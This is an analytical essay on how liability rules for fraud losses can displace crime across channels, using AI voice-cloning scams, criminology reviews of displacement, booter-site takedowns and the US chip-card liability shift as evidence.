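# How Liability Rules Shape Where AI Misuse Moves

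## How assigning losses can move crime

A liability allocation rule is a law, contract or network rule that decides who pays when a third party's crime causes a loss. For example, these rules determine whether a shop or a bank bears the cost of a stolen card, and whether a website owes anything for what its users post. The usual argument for making a firm pay for fraud is that it will then work harder to stop it. But fraudsters can respond too, by moving to a bank, website or software that the rule does not cover. Criminologists call this displacement, which means that a crime prevented in one place, form or channel happens in another instead. AI misuse raises the same problem because a scammer can choose among voice models as well as banks.

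Two news reports from 2026 describe scams that used AI to impersonate people. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) covers one case. *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) covers another, in which an 86-year-old woman put her money into a fake cryptocurrency platform after scammers used an AI-made likeness of Canada's prime minister. Suppose a retired man answers an investment advert on social media and leaves his phone number. A week later he gets a call in his daughter's voice, which the scammers have copied from a video she posted. The caller says she is in trouble and needs £1,000 at once, so he logs in to his bank and sends it. The banking industry classes this as authorised push payment fraud because the victim was deceived into making the payment himself.

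Six parties could end up paying for it:

- The victim, who bears the loss if no rule says otherwise. He could have rung his daughter back, or asked for a family safe word, which is the precaution that Arshad's article recommends.
- The sending bank, which could have held up a first payment to an unfamiliar account.
- The receiving bank, which gave the scammers an account and could have frozen it.
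- The platform that sold the advert.
- The telecom firm that carried the call.
- The developer of the voice model, which could have demanded proof that the daughter agreed to the copying.

### Why someone other than the criminal pays

Holding scammers liable for the losses they cause achieves little. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, traces the early American disputes over online defamation to posts by people who were hard to find and probably judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, having nothing more to lose. The threat of damages therefore weakens as the harm outgrows the assets, and it has almost no force against a scammer abroad using a false name. One remedy Shavell considers is extending liability to other parties who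 have some relationship with the wrongdoer. This reduces risk to the degree that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. A bank plainly has the assets, but it is less clear that it can control a stranger who opened an account last month, and less clear still that a company can control a stranger who used its software.

Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, gave the standard answer to which of the six should bear the loss. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that he wanted to replace the search for fault with liability for the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. He aimed to minimise the total cost of injuries and their prevention, of spreading the risk, and of administering the system. A court using this test only has to identify the party best placed to weigh accidents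 against precautions and to act on the result, without deciding whether the defendant ought to have prevented the accident.

In the invented scam, that probably means one of the banks. A bank handles thousands of transfers and can compare them, while the father will get such a call once in his life. But the test leaves plenty of room for dispute. *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig 2024) applies it to social media and concludes that actors other than the platforms should carry significant responsibility for reducing harmful content. The test also works best when one party is clearly best placed to prevent the loss. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on the lawyers, bankers and accountants who vet corporate deals, objects that earlier scholars assumed a single firm guards each transaction, when usually several interdependent firms do. When two banks, a platform and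 a phone company are all involved in the same scam, each firm's best precaution depends on what the others are doing.

A more serious difficulty is that Calabresi was writing about accidents. Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 ruling by a Venice court on a girl who fell against the glass wall of her school gym. The judge held the school authorities liable, partly reasoning that the cost should fall on the party best able to control the risk and invest in precautions. After the accident the school began to use unbreakable glass, which ended that danger without moving it to another school. But a scammer turned away by one bank looks for another, so the party that can most cheaply block a scam at one point may not be the party that can most cheaply prevent it.

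Reinier Kraakman, a Harvard law professor, accounted for this problem in his theory of gatekeeper liability, which concerned deliberate wrongdoing. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) defined this as liability imposed on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who declines to sign or a bank that declines to open an account. Zittrain quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using it: the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it; gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act; legal rules can induce them to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost; and they can prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Displacement is a failure of the last condition. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that success against intentional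 misconduct depends in large part on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers.

Gatekeepers also differ in how much they can see. Zittrain borrows Kraakman's distinction between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A bank that refuses payments to a list of known bad accounts is a bouncer. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own servers, could in principle be a chaperone, because every request passes through its systems. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot play either role once people have copies.

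### Care, activity and when the firm has to pay

A liability rule has to settle when a party pays as well as which party pays. Under negligence, a firm pays only for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the choice between these rules affects how much business a firm does as well as how carefully it does it.

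Shavell's example is taxis that hit pedestrians. Negligence and strict liability both give taxi drivers a reason to drive carefully. But under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Fares therefore don't cover the cost of those injuries, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Under strict liability, drivers raise fares by the expected cost of the injuries, and people take fewer rides. In Shavell's terms, both rules govern the level of care, but only strict liability also governs the driver's level of activity.

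A negligence rule likewise gives a bank a reason to install the required checks, but not to send fewer instant transfers. A strict rule also gives it a reason to slow those transfers down, charge for them, or drop the customers most likely to cause a claim. Fewer taxi rides are a benefit because they mean fewer injured pedestrians. The benefit is much less certain for fraud, because the customers a bank drops, including the scammers among them, will find another provider.

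The judgment-proof problem affects firms as well as criminals, and Shavell's 1986 article shows that it is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a firm with $30,000 in assets might cause a $100,000 loss, and a $2,700 safeguard would cut the chance of that loss from 10% to 2% (the safeguard figures are invented). The safeguard prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. Under strict liability, the firm can lose only its $30,000, so the safeguard saves it 8% of that, or $2,400, and it doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard frees the firm from all liability, which saves it 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so it buys the safeguard.

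Liability can also discourage monitoring. Kraakman's survey reports Jennifer Arlen's argument that a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes may avoid looking for misconduct if what it finds can help prove the case against it. A different rule created a similar incentive online. In 1995, as Zittrain recounts, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards, and acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the decision by statute the following year.

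A full refund from the bank also gives customers less reason to check before they pay, though few people who think they are hearing a frightened daughter will be thinking about refunds. More generally, Shavell (in the 1980 article) proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both injurers and victims the right incentives, since each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right level of activity.

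### Moving crimes, moving losses and departing firms

People who discuss these rules often run together three effects that call for different evidence.

Displacement changes what criminals do, whereas loss shifting changes only who pays. If a law obliges the bank to refund the father, as Britain's refund rule does for many bank transfer scams, £1,000 moves from the bank's account to his and the scammers keep the £1,000 they took. Fraud would then appear to have risen to someone who looked only at the bank's books, and to have fallen to someone who looked only at victims' final losses. Federal law in the United States has long capped what consumers owe for unauthorised card payments, a rule of the same type that *Private Disordering*, an article on card fraud losses, defends at length. Shifting a loss may be worth doing for the victim's sake alone. It may also lead the new payer to block more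 crime, but that second effect needs its own evidence.

A firm can also leave the market. A bank might stop offering instant transfers to new payees, or a voice-cloning company might close its service in one country. Fraud through that channel then falls to zero, which looks like success in the statistics, but honest customers lose the service too. If a payment firm handles half as many scam payments as before and half as many lawful ones, each transfer is as risky as it was. Telling withdrawal apart from better prevention therefore requires counting lawful business as well as crime.

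### A model of the criminal's choice

How much does it matter if criminals move? A small model helps. Call each route to a victim or a tool a channel, and say that a rule covers some channels and leaves others uncovered. Criminals pick the channel with the highest expected profit per attempt:

profit per attempt = success rate × takings from a success − cost of an attempt

Criminals' attempts succeed 5% of the time in channel A and 3% of the time in channel B. In both, an attempt costs £10 and a success brings in £1,000. The average profit per attempt is £40 in A and £20 in B, so criminals make all 1,000 of their attempts in A. Fifty succeed, and the loss is £50,000, whoever bears it.

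Now a new rule makes the firm that runs A pay for losses there. The firm adds checks that cut A's success rate to 2%, which makes an attempt there worth £10. Every attempt moves to B, which the rule does not cover. Thirty succeed, and total losses still fall by 40%, to £30,000.

The displacement ratio is the rise in uncovered losses caused by a rule, divided by the fall in covered losses. Here it is £30,000 over £50,000, or 0.6, so each pound of fraud kept out of A added 60p of fraud in B. The rule reduced total losses if the ratio is below 1 and increased them if it is above 1. The ratio is negative if crime falls in uncovered channels too, an effect that criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In real cases, the rise caused by the rule is hard to measure because losses in B might have been rising anyway, so the analyst has to estimate what they would have been without the rule.

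The ratio came out below 1 because criminals had chosen A as the more profitable channel, and when takings and costs are equal, the less profitable channel must have a lower success rate. If takings or costs differ, the ratio can exceed 1, because criminals rank channels by profit but the harm to victims is the takings. Suppose an attempt in B costs £60 and has a 3% chance of taking £3,000. Its expected profit is £30, still less than A's original £40, so criminals switch to B only after the rule. If they can afford the same 1,000 attempts, they take £90,000. The ratio is then 1.8, so victims lose more than they did before the rule.

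The example so far assumes that moving is free. In practice, scammers may need new accounts, a new script, or a model that will do what they ask. With the original figures, moving from A to B gains a scammer £10 an attempt, or £10,000 over 1,000 attempts. Scammers won't move if switching costs more than that.

| Case | Loss in A | Loss in B | Total loss | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
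| Before the rule | £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 | none |
| A falls to 2%, switching is free | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 | 0.6 |
| A falls to 2%, switching costs too much for half the attempts | £10,000 | £15,000 | £25,000 | 0.375 |
| A falls to 2%, switching costs too much for all | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 | 0 |
| A falls to 3.5%, switching is free | £35,000 | £0 | £35,000 | 0 |

In the bottom row, a weaker rule brings A down to only 3.5%. An attempt there is still worth £25, which is more than at B, so criminals stay where they are. Displacement is zero, but the result is the worst of any version of the rule in the table. A finding of no displacement can therefore mean either that a rule worked well or that it had little effect.

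The economist Dean Yang gave the switching decision a fuller treatment. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, modelled importers who choose between two ways of evading customs duty in the Philippines. Each method has a fixed cost, such as forged papers or a front company, and a variable cost that rises with the square of the share of goods smuggled. Write D for the total duty on a firm's imports, F1 and F2 for the fixed costs of the old and new methods, and v1 and v2 for their variable-cost parameters. If the new method costs more to set up but less to run, the firm switches when

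D > 2 × √( v1 × v2 × (F2 − F1) ÷ (v1 − v2) )

Enforcement against the old method raises v1, which lowers the threshold for switching to a new one. Firms with a lot of duty at stake then switch, while small firms keep using the old method.

Yang's model also shows how a crackdown can increase total crime. As a made-up example, let D be 100, v1 100, v2 80, F1 zero and F2 10. A firm's most profitable share to smuggle is D ÷ 2v, so under the old method it smuggles 50% of its goods and makes 25, compared with 21.25 under the new one. Enforcement then raises v1 to 125, which cuts the old method's profit to 20. The firm now pays to set up the new method and, because that method is cheaper to run, smuggles 62.5% of its goods. A firm whose D is 90 would keep the old method and smuggle less than before.

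Scale matters in the same way for scams, and AI could lead a gang to change channels even if the liability rule stays the same. Suppose it costs £20,000 to set up in channel B. A gang making 1,000 attempts would gain £10,000 from the move before that cost, so it stays where it is. If cloned voices and automated calls let the same gang make 10,000 attempts, the gain is £100,000 and it moves. AI might also lower the set-up cost, which would make moving more profitable. This is a deduction from the model, and it holds only to the extent that real offenders choose by profit and know how much they could make elsewhere.

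## What crime research has found about displacement

In the last section's model, criminals move to whichever channel pays best. Criminologists have long tested how far real offenders do this, mostly by tracking burglary, robbery and drug dealing after police or property owners make these crimes harder. They usually find that less crime moves than people fear. But most of this evidence comes from crimes in physical places, and a scammer who loses one way of reaching victims doesn't have to travel to use another.

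### Six ways a crime can move

Criminologists sort displacement by what the offender changes. Most of the examples below come from a review of studies published up to March 2021 by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

- Place: the offender commits the same crime somewhere else, often just outside the area that the police are patrolling.
- Time: the offender waits, typically because a patrol looks temporary.
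- Target: the offender picks a different victim. After one scheme to mark household property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose.
- Method: the offender commits the same crime in another way, as card fraudsters did when chips made counterfeit cards harder to use in shops.
- Offence: the offender takes up a different crime. After one area introduced burglary security devices, thefts of vehicles and bicycles went up, and so did robbery.
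- Offender: someone new takes the opportunity. When the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking.

Liability rules apply to channels rather than neighbourhoods. If one bank turns a scammer away, the scammer will probably change target or method, or leave the work to another gang, without physically moving.

### Why many offenders stay put

*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) contrasts two accounts of what happens when a crime becomes harder. On the deterministic account, unemployment, subculture or some other lasting influence drives people to offend, so someone prevented from committing one crime will attempt another. According to rational choice theory, offenders weigh effort and risk against reward, so they will attempt another crime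 only if it seems worthwhile.

Displacement is consistent with rational choice, which the channel model assumes. In that model, every attempt moves when switching involves no effort or risk and the second-best channel offers a greater reward. On the street, however, switching usually involves some of both. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for police officers, lists the obstacles. Offenders know a limited number of places and techniques, need time to scout new ones, and in drug and prostitution markets meet rivals who defend their turf. The likelihood of displacement therefore falls with distance from the original spot, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay.

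Two of the guide's cases involve money. In the early 1990s New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines, and crime at the machines fell with no sign of a shift to bank robbery or other robbery. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, again with no sign that offenders had moved to other likely crimes. The Swedish case gives some support to having banks do more checks. But according to the guide, displacement is more likely among career criminals and people who offend for money than among opportunists, and organised scammers belong to both of those groups.

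The same reasoning explains diffusion of benefits. Some offenders hear that a crackdown has begun but don't know exactly which places it covers, so they also stay away from places outside it. Others decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort.

### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder by changing the setting, for example with better locks or cameras. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of movement, so the review contains 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

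According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, the 26% is the share of observations in which the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved. A slight rise nearby therefore counts as much as a large one. Only 13 of the studies had the data to compare the increase elsewhere with the reduction in the target area. In those, when crime did move to another place, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction, and diffusion was the more likely outcome.

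The police guide breaks down 572 of the observations by type:

| What the evaluators checked for | Observations | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Change of offence | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Change of target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Change of method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Change of time | 31 | 11 | 5 |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied only because of the first row. Without it, 300 observations remain, with displacement in 84 (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). So for the kinds of movement that a liability rule is most likely to cause, evaluators found displacement more often than diffusion. This may overstate the problem, since evaluators probably look for a change of method mainly when they already suspect one. Still, the overall figures are a poor guide to what happens when a rule covers one channel and leaves another open.

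Bowers and colleagues asked the same question about policing. They found 44 evaluations of crackdowns, extra patrols and similar work in small areas. Sixteen of these had crime counts from before and after for a treated area, a "catchment" area where crime might go (usually a ring around the treated one), and a control area. For each treated or catchment area they calculated

odds ratio = (crimes before × control crimes after) ÷ (crimes after × control crimes before)

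An odds ratio above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control area. Some studies offered several sets of counts, so the reviewers calculated averages from both the most and the least favourable sets. The most favourable sets gave 1.39 for treated areas, meaning that crime ended up 28% below the level implied by the control area's trend, and 1.14 for catchments. The least favourable sets gave 1.15 for treated areas and 1.04 for catchments, though the catchment figure is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Neither catchment average indicates displacement.

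As the channel model showed, a measure too weak to deter anyone also displaces nobody. Bowers and colleagues therefore looked separately at five non-randomised studies in which crime in the treated area had clearly fallen. The odds ratios were 1.61 in the treated areas and 1.20 in the catchments. Five randomised trials, the strongest design, gave 1.34 and 1.15. Diffusion was therefore clearer where the policing had worked or the study was better designed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that successful policing just moves crime next door.

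A different problem matters more for liability rules. Arrests may explain the pattern, because someone in jail can't offend in the next street, and a rule that makes a bank pay involves no arrests. Bowers and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this explanation, but they reply that Guerette and Bowers found much the same pattern for measures that mostly don't put anyone in jail.

Studies that check only the surrounding streets may miss crime that moves farther away. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014) gathered 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than a crime hot spot, and could combine 20 of them statistically. On average, crime fell significantly in the areas where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

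In the CREST review, 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement (55%) found some, while 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion found it. The 55% is much higher than Guerette and Bowers's 26% partly because CREST counted studies, so a study with one positive result among several checks counted as finding displacement. CREST also warns that studies often don't report how much harm was displaced compared with how much was prevented.

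### Measuring how much crime moved

The usual measure of size is the weighted displacement quotient, which two authors of the policing review had devised earlier. It needs crime counts for a response area (R), a buffer area where crime might go (D) and a control area (C), each before (b) and after (a) the measure. The formula, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is

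WDQ = (Da ÷ Ca − Db ÷ Cb) ÷ (Ra ÷ Ca − Rb ÷ Cb)

The numerator is the change in the buffer and the denominator is the change in the response area, both relative to the control. A positive result means diffusion, if the measure worked. A result between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a result below −1 means displacement exceeded the gain.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* describes a real police project in Lancashire, in the north of England, that tackled crime and disorder in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes. The expected figures below are based on the control area, where crime rose by about 3%.

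| Area | Crimes before | Expected after | Actual after | Crimes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 207 | 214 | 110 | 104 |
| Buffer | 178 | 184 | 157 | 27 |
| Control | 308 | – | 318 | – |

The quotient is 27 ÷ 104, or 0.26, which means that for every four crimes prevented in the neighbourhood, the buffer around it also had roughly one fewer. The published illustration gives 0.411, which is an arithmetic error. If the buffer had ended with 240 crimes, 56 more than expected, the quotient would have been −0.54.

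If money lost replaces the counts, the quotient is the displacement ratio with its sign reversed, so a quotient of −0.54 is a ratio of 0.54. The quotient can therefore be used for fraud as well as burglary, if an analyst can identify the buffer and find a control that the measure did not affect. When the response area has barely changed, the denominator is close to zero and the result means very little.

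Choosing the buffer is hard because displaced crime can fall outside it. *NDC Crime Displacement*, from the National Evaluation of the NDC Programme, studied a British scheme to regenerate deprived neighbourhoods. It used five rings, each 200 metres wide, around every neighbourhood. The police guide reports that 2% of 383 such buffer zones showed displacement to another place and 23% showed diffusion. Rings like these will detect a burglar who moves three streets away, but they will miss one who moves to another town or takes up internet fraud, which the guide gives as an example of a switch that may go undetected. Only two of CREST's 69 studies found a change of offence, but that may be weak evidence of how often this happens, because an evaluator would have to guess the new offence to count it.

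Liability rules are almost absent from this literature. Bowers and colleagues excluded any measure that applied across a whole jurisdiction, as most liability laws do. Of their 44 studies, the closest to a liability rule is a single case of civil abatement, in which the authorities use civil law against a nuisance. Anyone evaluating a national law on who pays for fraud would also have no untreated area in the same country to use as a control.

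### Cyberattacks for hire

Online crime removes some of the obstacles that keep street offenders where they are. Distance is no longer a barrier, and one criminal can copy another's software in seconds. The best measurements of online displacement come from police action against "booters", websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young people trying to knock an opponent out of an online game.

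In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy machines, set up to look like computers that booters could exploit, to count attacks. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals, adjusting for growth and season, and estimated how far attacks fell below the expected level after each intervention. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to four attack datasets covering the larger seizures of 2022 and 2023.

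| Intervention | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
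| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No significant fall | – | Vu and colleagues |

Attacks recovered within about three months every time. Vu and colleagues say the 2018 recovery took about as long as the one after December 2022, although Collier and colleagues had measured it at ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the 2018 seizures, used traffic data from internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction. The drop in December 2022 may be partly seasonal. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

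An evaluator who stopped counting after a month would have called the 2022 operation a success and found little displacement. Any study with a short follow-up therefore calls for caution, whether it covers online or offline crime.

The sites came back much faster than the attacks did. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a web address almost identical to the old one. All 11 booters seized the following May returned, typically within two days, and nine of the 11 had been seized before. Customers could also use other booters in the meantime, since the December 2022 seizures took offline only about half of those then operating, according to Vu and colleagues.

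But the booter sites that returned after December 2022 drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals had. When people tried to reach seized booters, about three quarters of their internet addresses showed attempts to reach only one, which suggests that many users knew of no other. So familiarity seems to limit displacement online too, even though the next site is a click away.

Attacks recovered even though old customers had trouble finding the old sellers. After the 2018 seizures, the recovery came mostly from one surviving booter, which ended up with around 60% of the market. After the 2022 seizures, the big survivors kept growing at their previous pace, and Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small new booters. In the typology above, this is displacement of the offender, because someone new takes the opportunity. It is easier with booters than with burglary, because a burglar who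 quits takes much of his skill with him, while a new booter operator can reuse existing code. The code behind many booters has leaked, and one operator who quit after the 2022 seizures offered the source code for sale.

Sellers also seem to have changed method and jurisdiction. From March 2019, the attack totals that booters published kept growing while the decoy machines recorded a flatter trend. Collier and colleagues think that sellers were moving to networks of hijacked computers, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect. The share of seized domains that had been registered in the United States fell from 88% in the December 2022 seizure to 69% in the May 2023 seizure. The second seizure included only 13 domains, so the drop could be chance, but it is also consistent with sellers having learned that US companies would hand over their domains. A liability law that applies in only one country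 gives criminals the same reason to move.

Police pressure can also provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in reprisal.

Full displacement is not inevitable online. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, though the effect faded soon after the adverts stopped. Such warnings work best on people with little at stake. Fraud gangs have more to gain than teenagers with a grudge over a game, so they will probably try harder to find another channel, but the booter studies can't test that.

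The booter cases most like gatekeeper liability involved private firms. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, operators switched to cryptocurrency, but their revenue still fell. At vDOS, one of the largest booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal went on to pay in Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues describe. The business probably stayed profitable anyway until the police arrested its operators. HackForums closed its booter section after its owner had a phone call with an FBI agent, and the fall that followed was the longest-lasting in the table. A payment firm or a forum can evidently make a crime much less convenient, even when substitutes exist. But neither company was paying for the damage that booters did, so it is unclear whether liability for the losses would have made them act sooner.

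## Chip cards and the shift of fraud liability to merchants

Unlike PayPal and HackForums, American shops have to pay for some of the crime they fail to block. Since 1 October 2015, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have made a shop pay for fraud with a counterfeit card if the genuine card had a chip and the shop could not read chips. Some fraud probably moved online after the change, but a lot of it stayed in shops or went to fuel pumps, where the old technology still worked. Chips are usually said to have pushed fraud onto the internet, which would be a classic case of displacement, but the American evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

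### How a chip stops counterfeiting

A card's magnetic stripe carries a verification code, which the shop's terminal sends to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The code is the same for every payment, so anyone who copies the stripe can reuse it. Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* describes a relatively simple way to counterfeit cards using only a computer and a device that reads and writes stripes. The thief copies stolen data onto another card, and a prepaid gift card works well because it has no name on it.

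A chip makes a new code for each payment by combining a number specific to that transaction with the card's other data. A thief who records one payment gets a code that won't work for the next. But the chip isn't used when someone types a card number into a website. It also doesn't stop a thief who has the real card, so many countries require a PIN as well.

### The 2015 rule

Until October 2015, the issuer generally paid for in-person fraud, and the merchant generally paid for card-not-present fraud, in which the criminal uses card details remotely, mostly online. The new rule changed liability only for in-person fraud. The merchant now had to pay for fraud with a counterfeit card if the issuer had put a chip on the real card and the merchant had no terminal to read it. Otherwise, the issuer still paid. Mastercard, American Express and Discover applied a similar rule to lost and stolen cards,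 but Visa did not.

No law required the move to chip cards or the shift in liability. Cooper and Zywicki, two law professors, see the move to chips as an efficient private response to more capable fraudsters. The card networks enforce the liability rule through chargebacks, in which the issuer takes the money back from the account of the merchant, who can dispute the claim.

The internet was unusual among the channels the new rule did not cover, because merchants already paid for most fraud there and so had a reason to prevent it.

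For merchants, the rule resembles negligence with one precaution spelled out in advance. A merchant who installs the terminal owes almost nothing for counterfeits, however many get through. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, measured the difference with data from firms that process payments for merchants. In the rule's first year, merchants lost 0.02 basis points to fraud on in-person payments that used the chip and 9.24 on those that used the stripe. (A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, or $1 in every $10,000 spent.)

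Merchants with more to lose also seem to have switched sooner. Department stores lost 25.43 basis points on swiped payments and restaurants lost 2.99. Chips already accounted for 32% of in-person sales at department stores, but only 13% at restaurants. Part of that gap may exist because every new terminal had to be certified before it could take chip payments, and large merchants may have gone to the front of the queue.

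### The case that fraud moved online

Britain switched to chip cards between 2002 and 2006. Counterfeiting losses on British cards had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017, according to *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019). Card-not-present fraud grew from 2010 to 2017, when it reached £409.4 million, or 72% of British card fraud. A 2020 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City describes a similar rise in France after it switched in the early to mid-2000s. In Australia, the card networks' liability shifts took effect in April 2013 and April 2014. Card-not-present fraud there rose sharply in 2014 and made up 85% of card fraud by 2017.

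These totals overstate the effect of chips, because people were also doing more of their shopping online. The value of British card fraud rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, but fraud per pound spent fell slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points. In Australia the rate almost doubled, from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points, but some of that increase may also reflect spending that moved online, where fraud was already more common.

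The best American evidence for displacement is in Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, which reports a Federal Reserve survey of card networks. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. Fraud changed as follows:

| Credit and debit cards | Fraud in 2015 | Fraud in 2016 | Rate in 2015 (basis points) | Rate in 2016 (basis points) |
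|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | 12.17 | 9.34 |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | 15.45 | 18.71 |

Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion and in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, but these figures imply that remote spending also grew by about 11%. If both fraud rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, each kind of fraud would have come to about $3.8 billion in 2016. Remote fraud was $0.8 billion above that baseline and in-person fraud was $0.9 billion below it, which gives a displacement ratio of 0.9. Without this adjustment, the ratio would be 1.5, which would mean that the switch to chips increased total fraud.

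The remote fraud rate was probably rising anyway. In a separate survey of banks in the same report, the rate on debit cards rose by about 2 basis points a year between 2012 and 2015. If the rate on all cards would have kept rising at that pace without chips, the switch accounts for only about $0.3 billion of the increase in remote fraud, and the ratio drops to roughly a third. The answer therefore depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the switch. Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited inferences.

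They also found that fraud by people who applied for cards in a false or stolen name rose from $210 million to $360 million. A chip does not prevent this kind of fraud, because the bank sends the fraudster a genuine card.

### A longer look at debit cards

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, tested the usual account over a longer period in two 2025 briefings. Both cover debit cards, which run on two kinds of network in the United States. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, use the same system as credit cards and traditionally relied on a signature. Single-message networks, such as STAR and PULSE, grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally rely on a PIN.

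Hayashi's May 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed found that card-not-present fraud rose no faster after the October 2015 liability shift than before it, which is evidence against the claim that chips drove fraud online. On dual-message networks, the fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, when hardly anyone was paying by chip. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 over the two years after that. On single-message networks, it rose by more than 6 basis points in the two years before the shift and by less than 3 in the two years after, and then it fell.

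The other briefing, which the Kansas City Fed published in February 2025, covers in-person fraud. A Kansas City Fed update from February 2026 adds figures for 2023.

| In-person debit fraud (basis points) | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen, dual-message | 1.6 | – | 4.5 | 4.8 |
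| Lost or stolen, single-message | 1.1 | 1.6 | about 1.6 | 2.2 |

On dual-message networks, counterfeiting fell at first but was back at its old level by 2021, although nearly 90% of in-person debit payments used chips by 2022. Criminals therefore had little reason to give up counterfeiting, which is probably a large part of why debit fraud did not surge online.

Hayashi's first explanation for why the chip achieved so little is that the magnetic stripe still worked. Criminals hide card readers in fuel pumps and cash machines, copy the data onto a new card, and damage that card's chip. When a shop's terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back on the stripe. The issuer generally pays for fraud on these fallback payments, so a merchant who has bought a chip terminal has little financial reason to refuse the swipe.

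Dual-message networks also didn't require a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring a signature. Fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled on those networks between 2015 and 2021, but rose only slightly on the networks that mostly use PINs. Both kinds of network adopted chips over the same period, so the PIN networks are the closest thing to a control group in the debit data. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much PINs reduce fraud, because a thief who doesn't know the PIN will choose a payment that doesn't need one.

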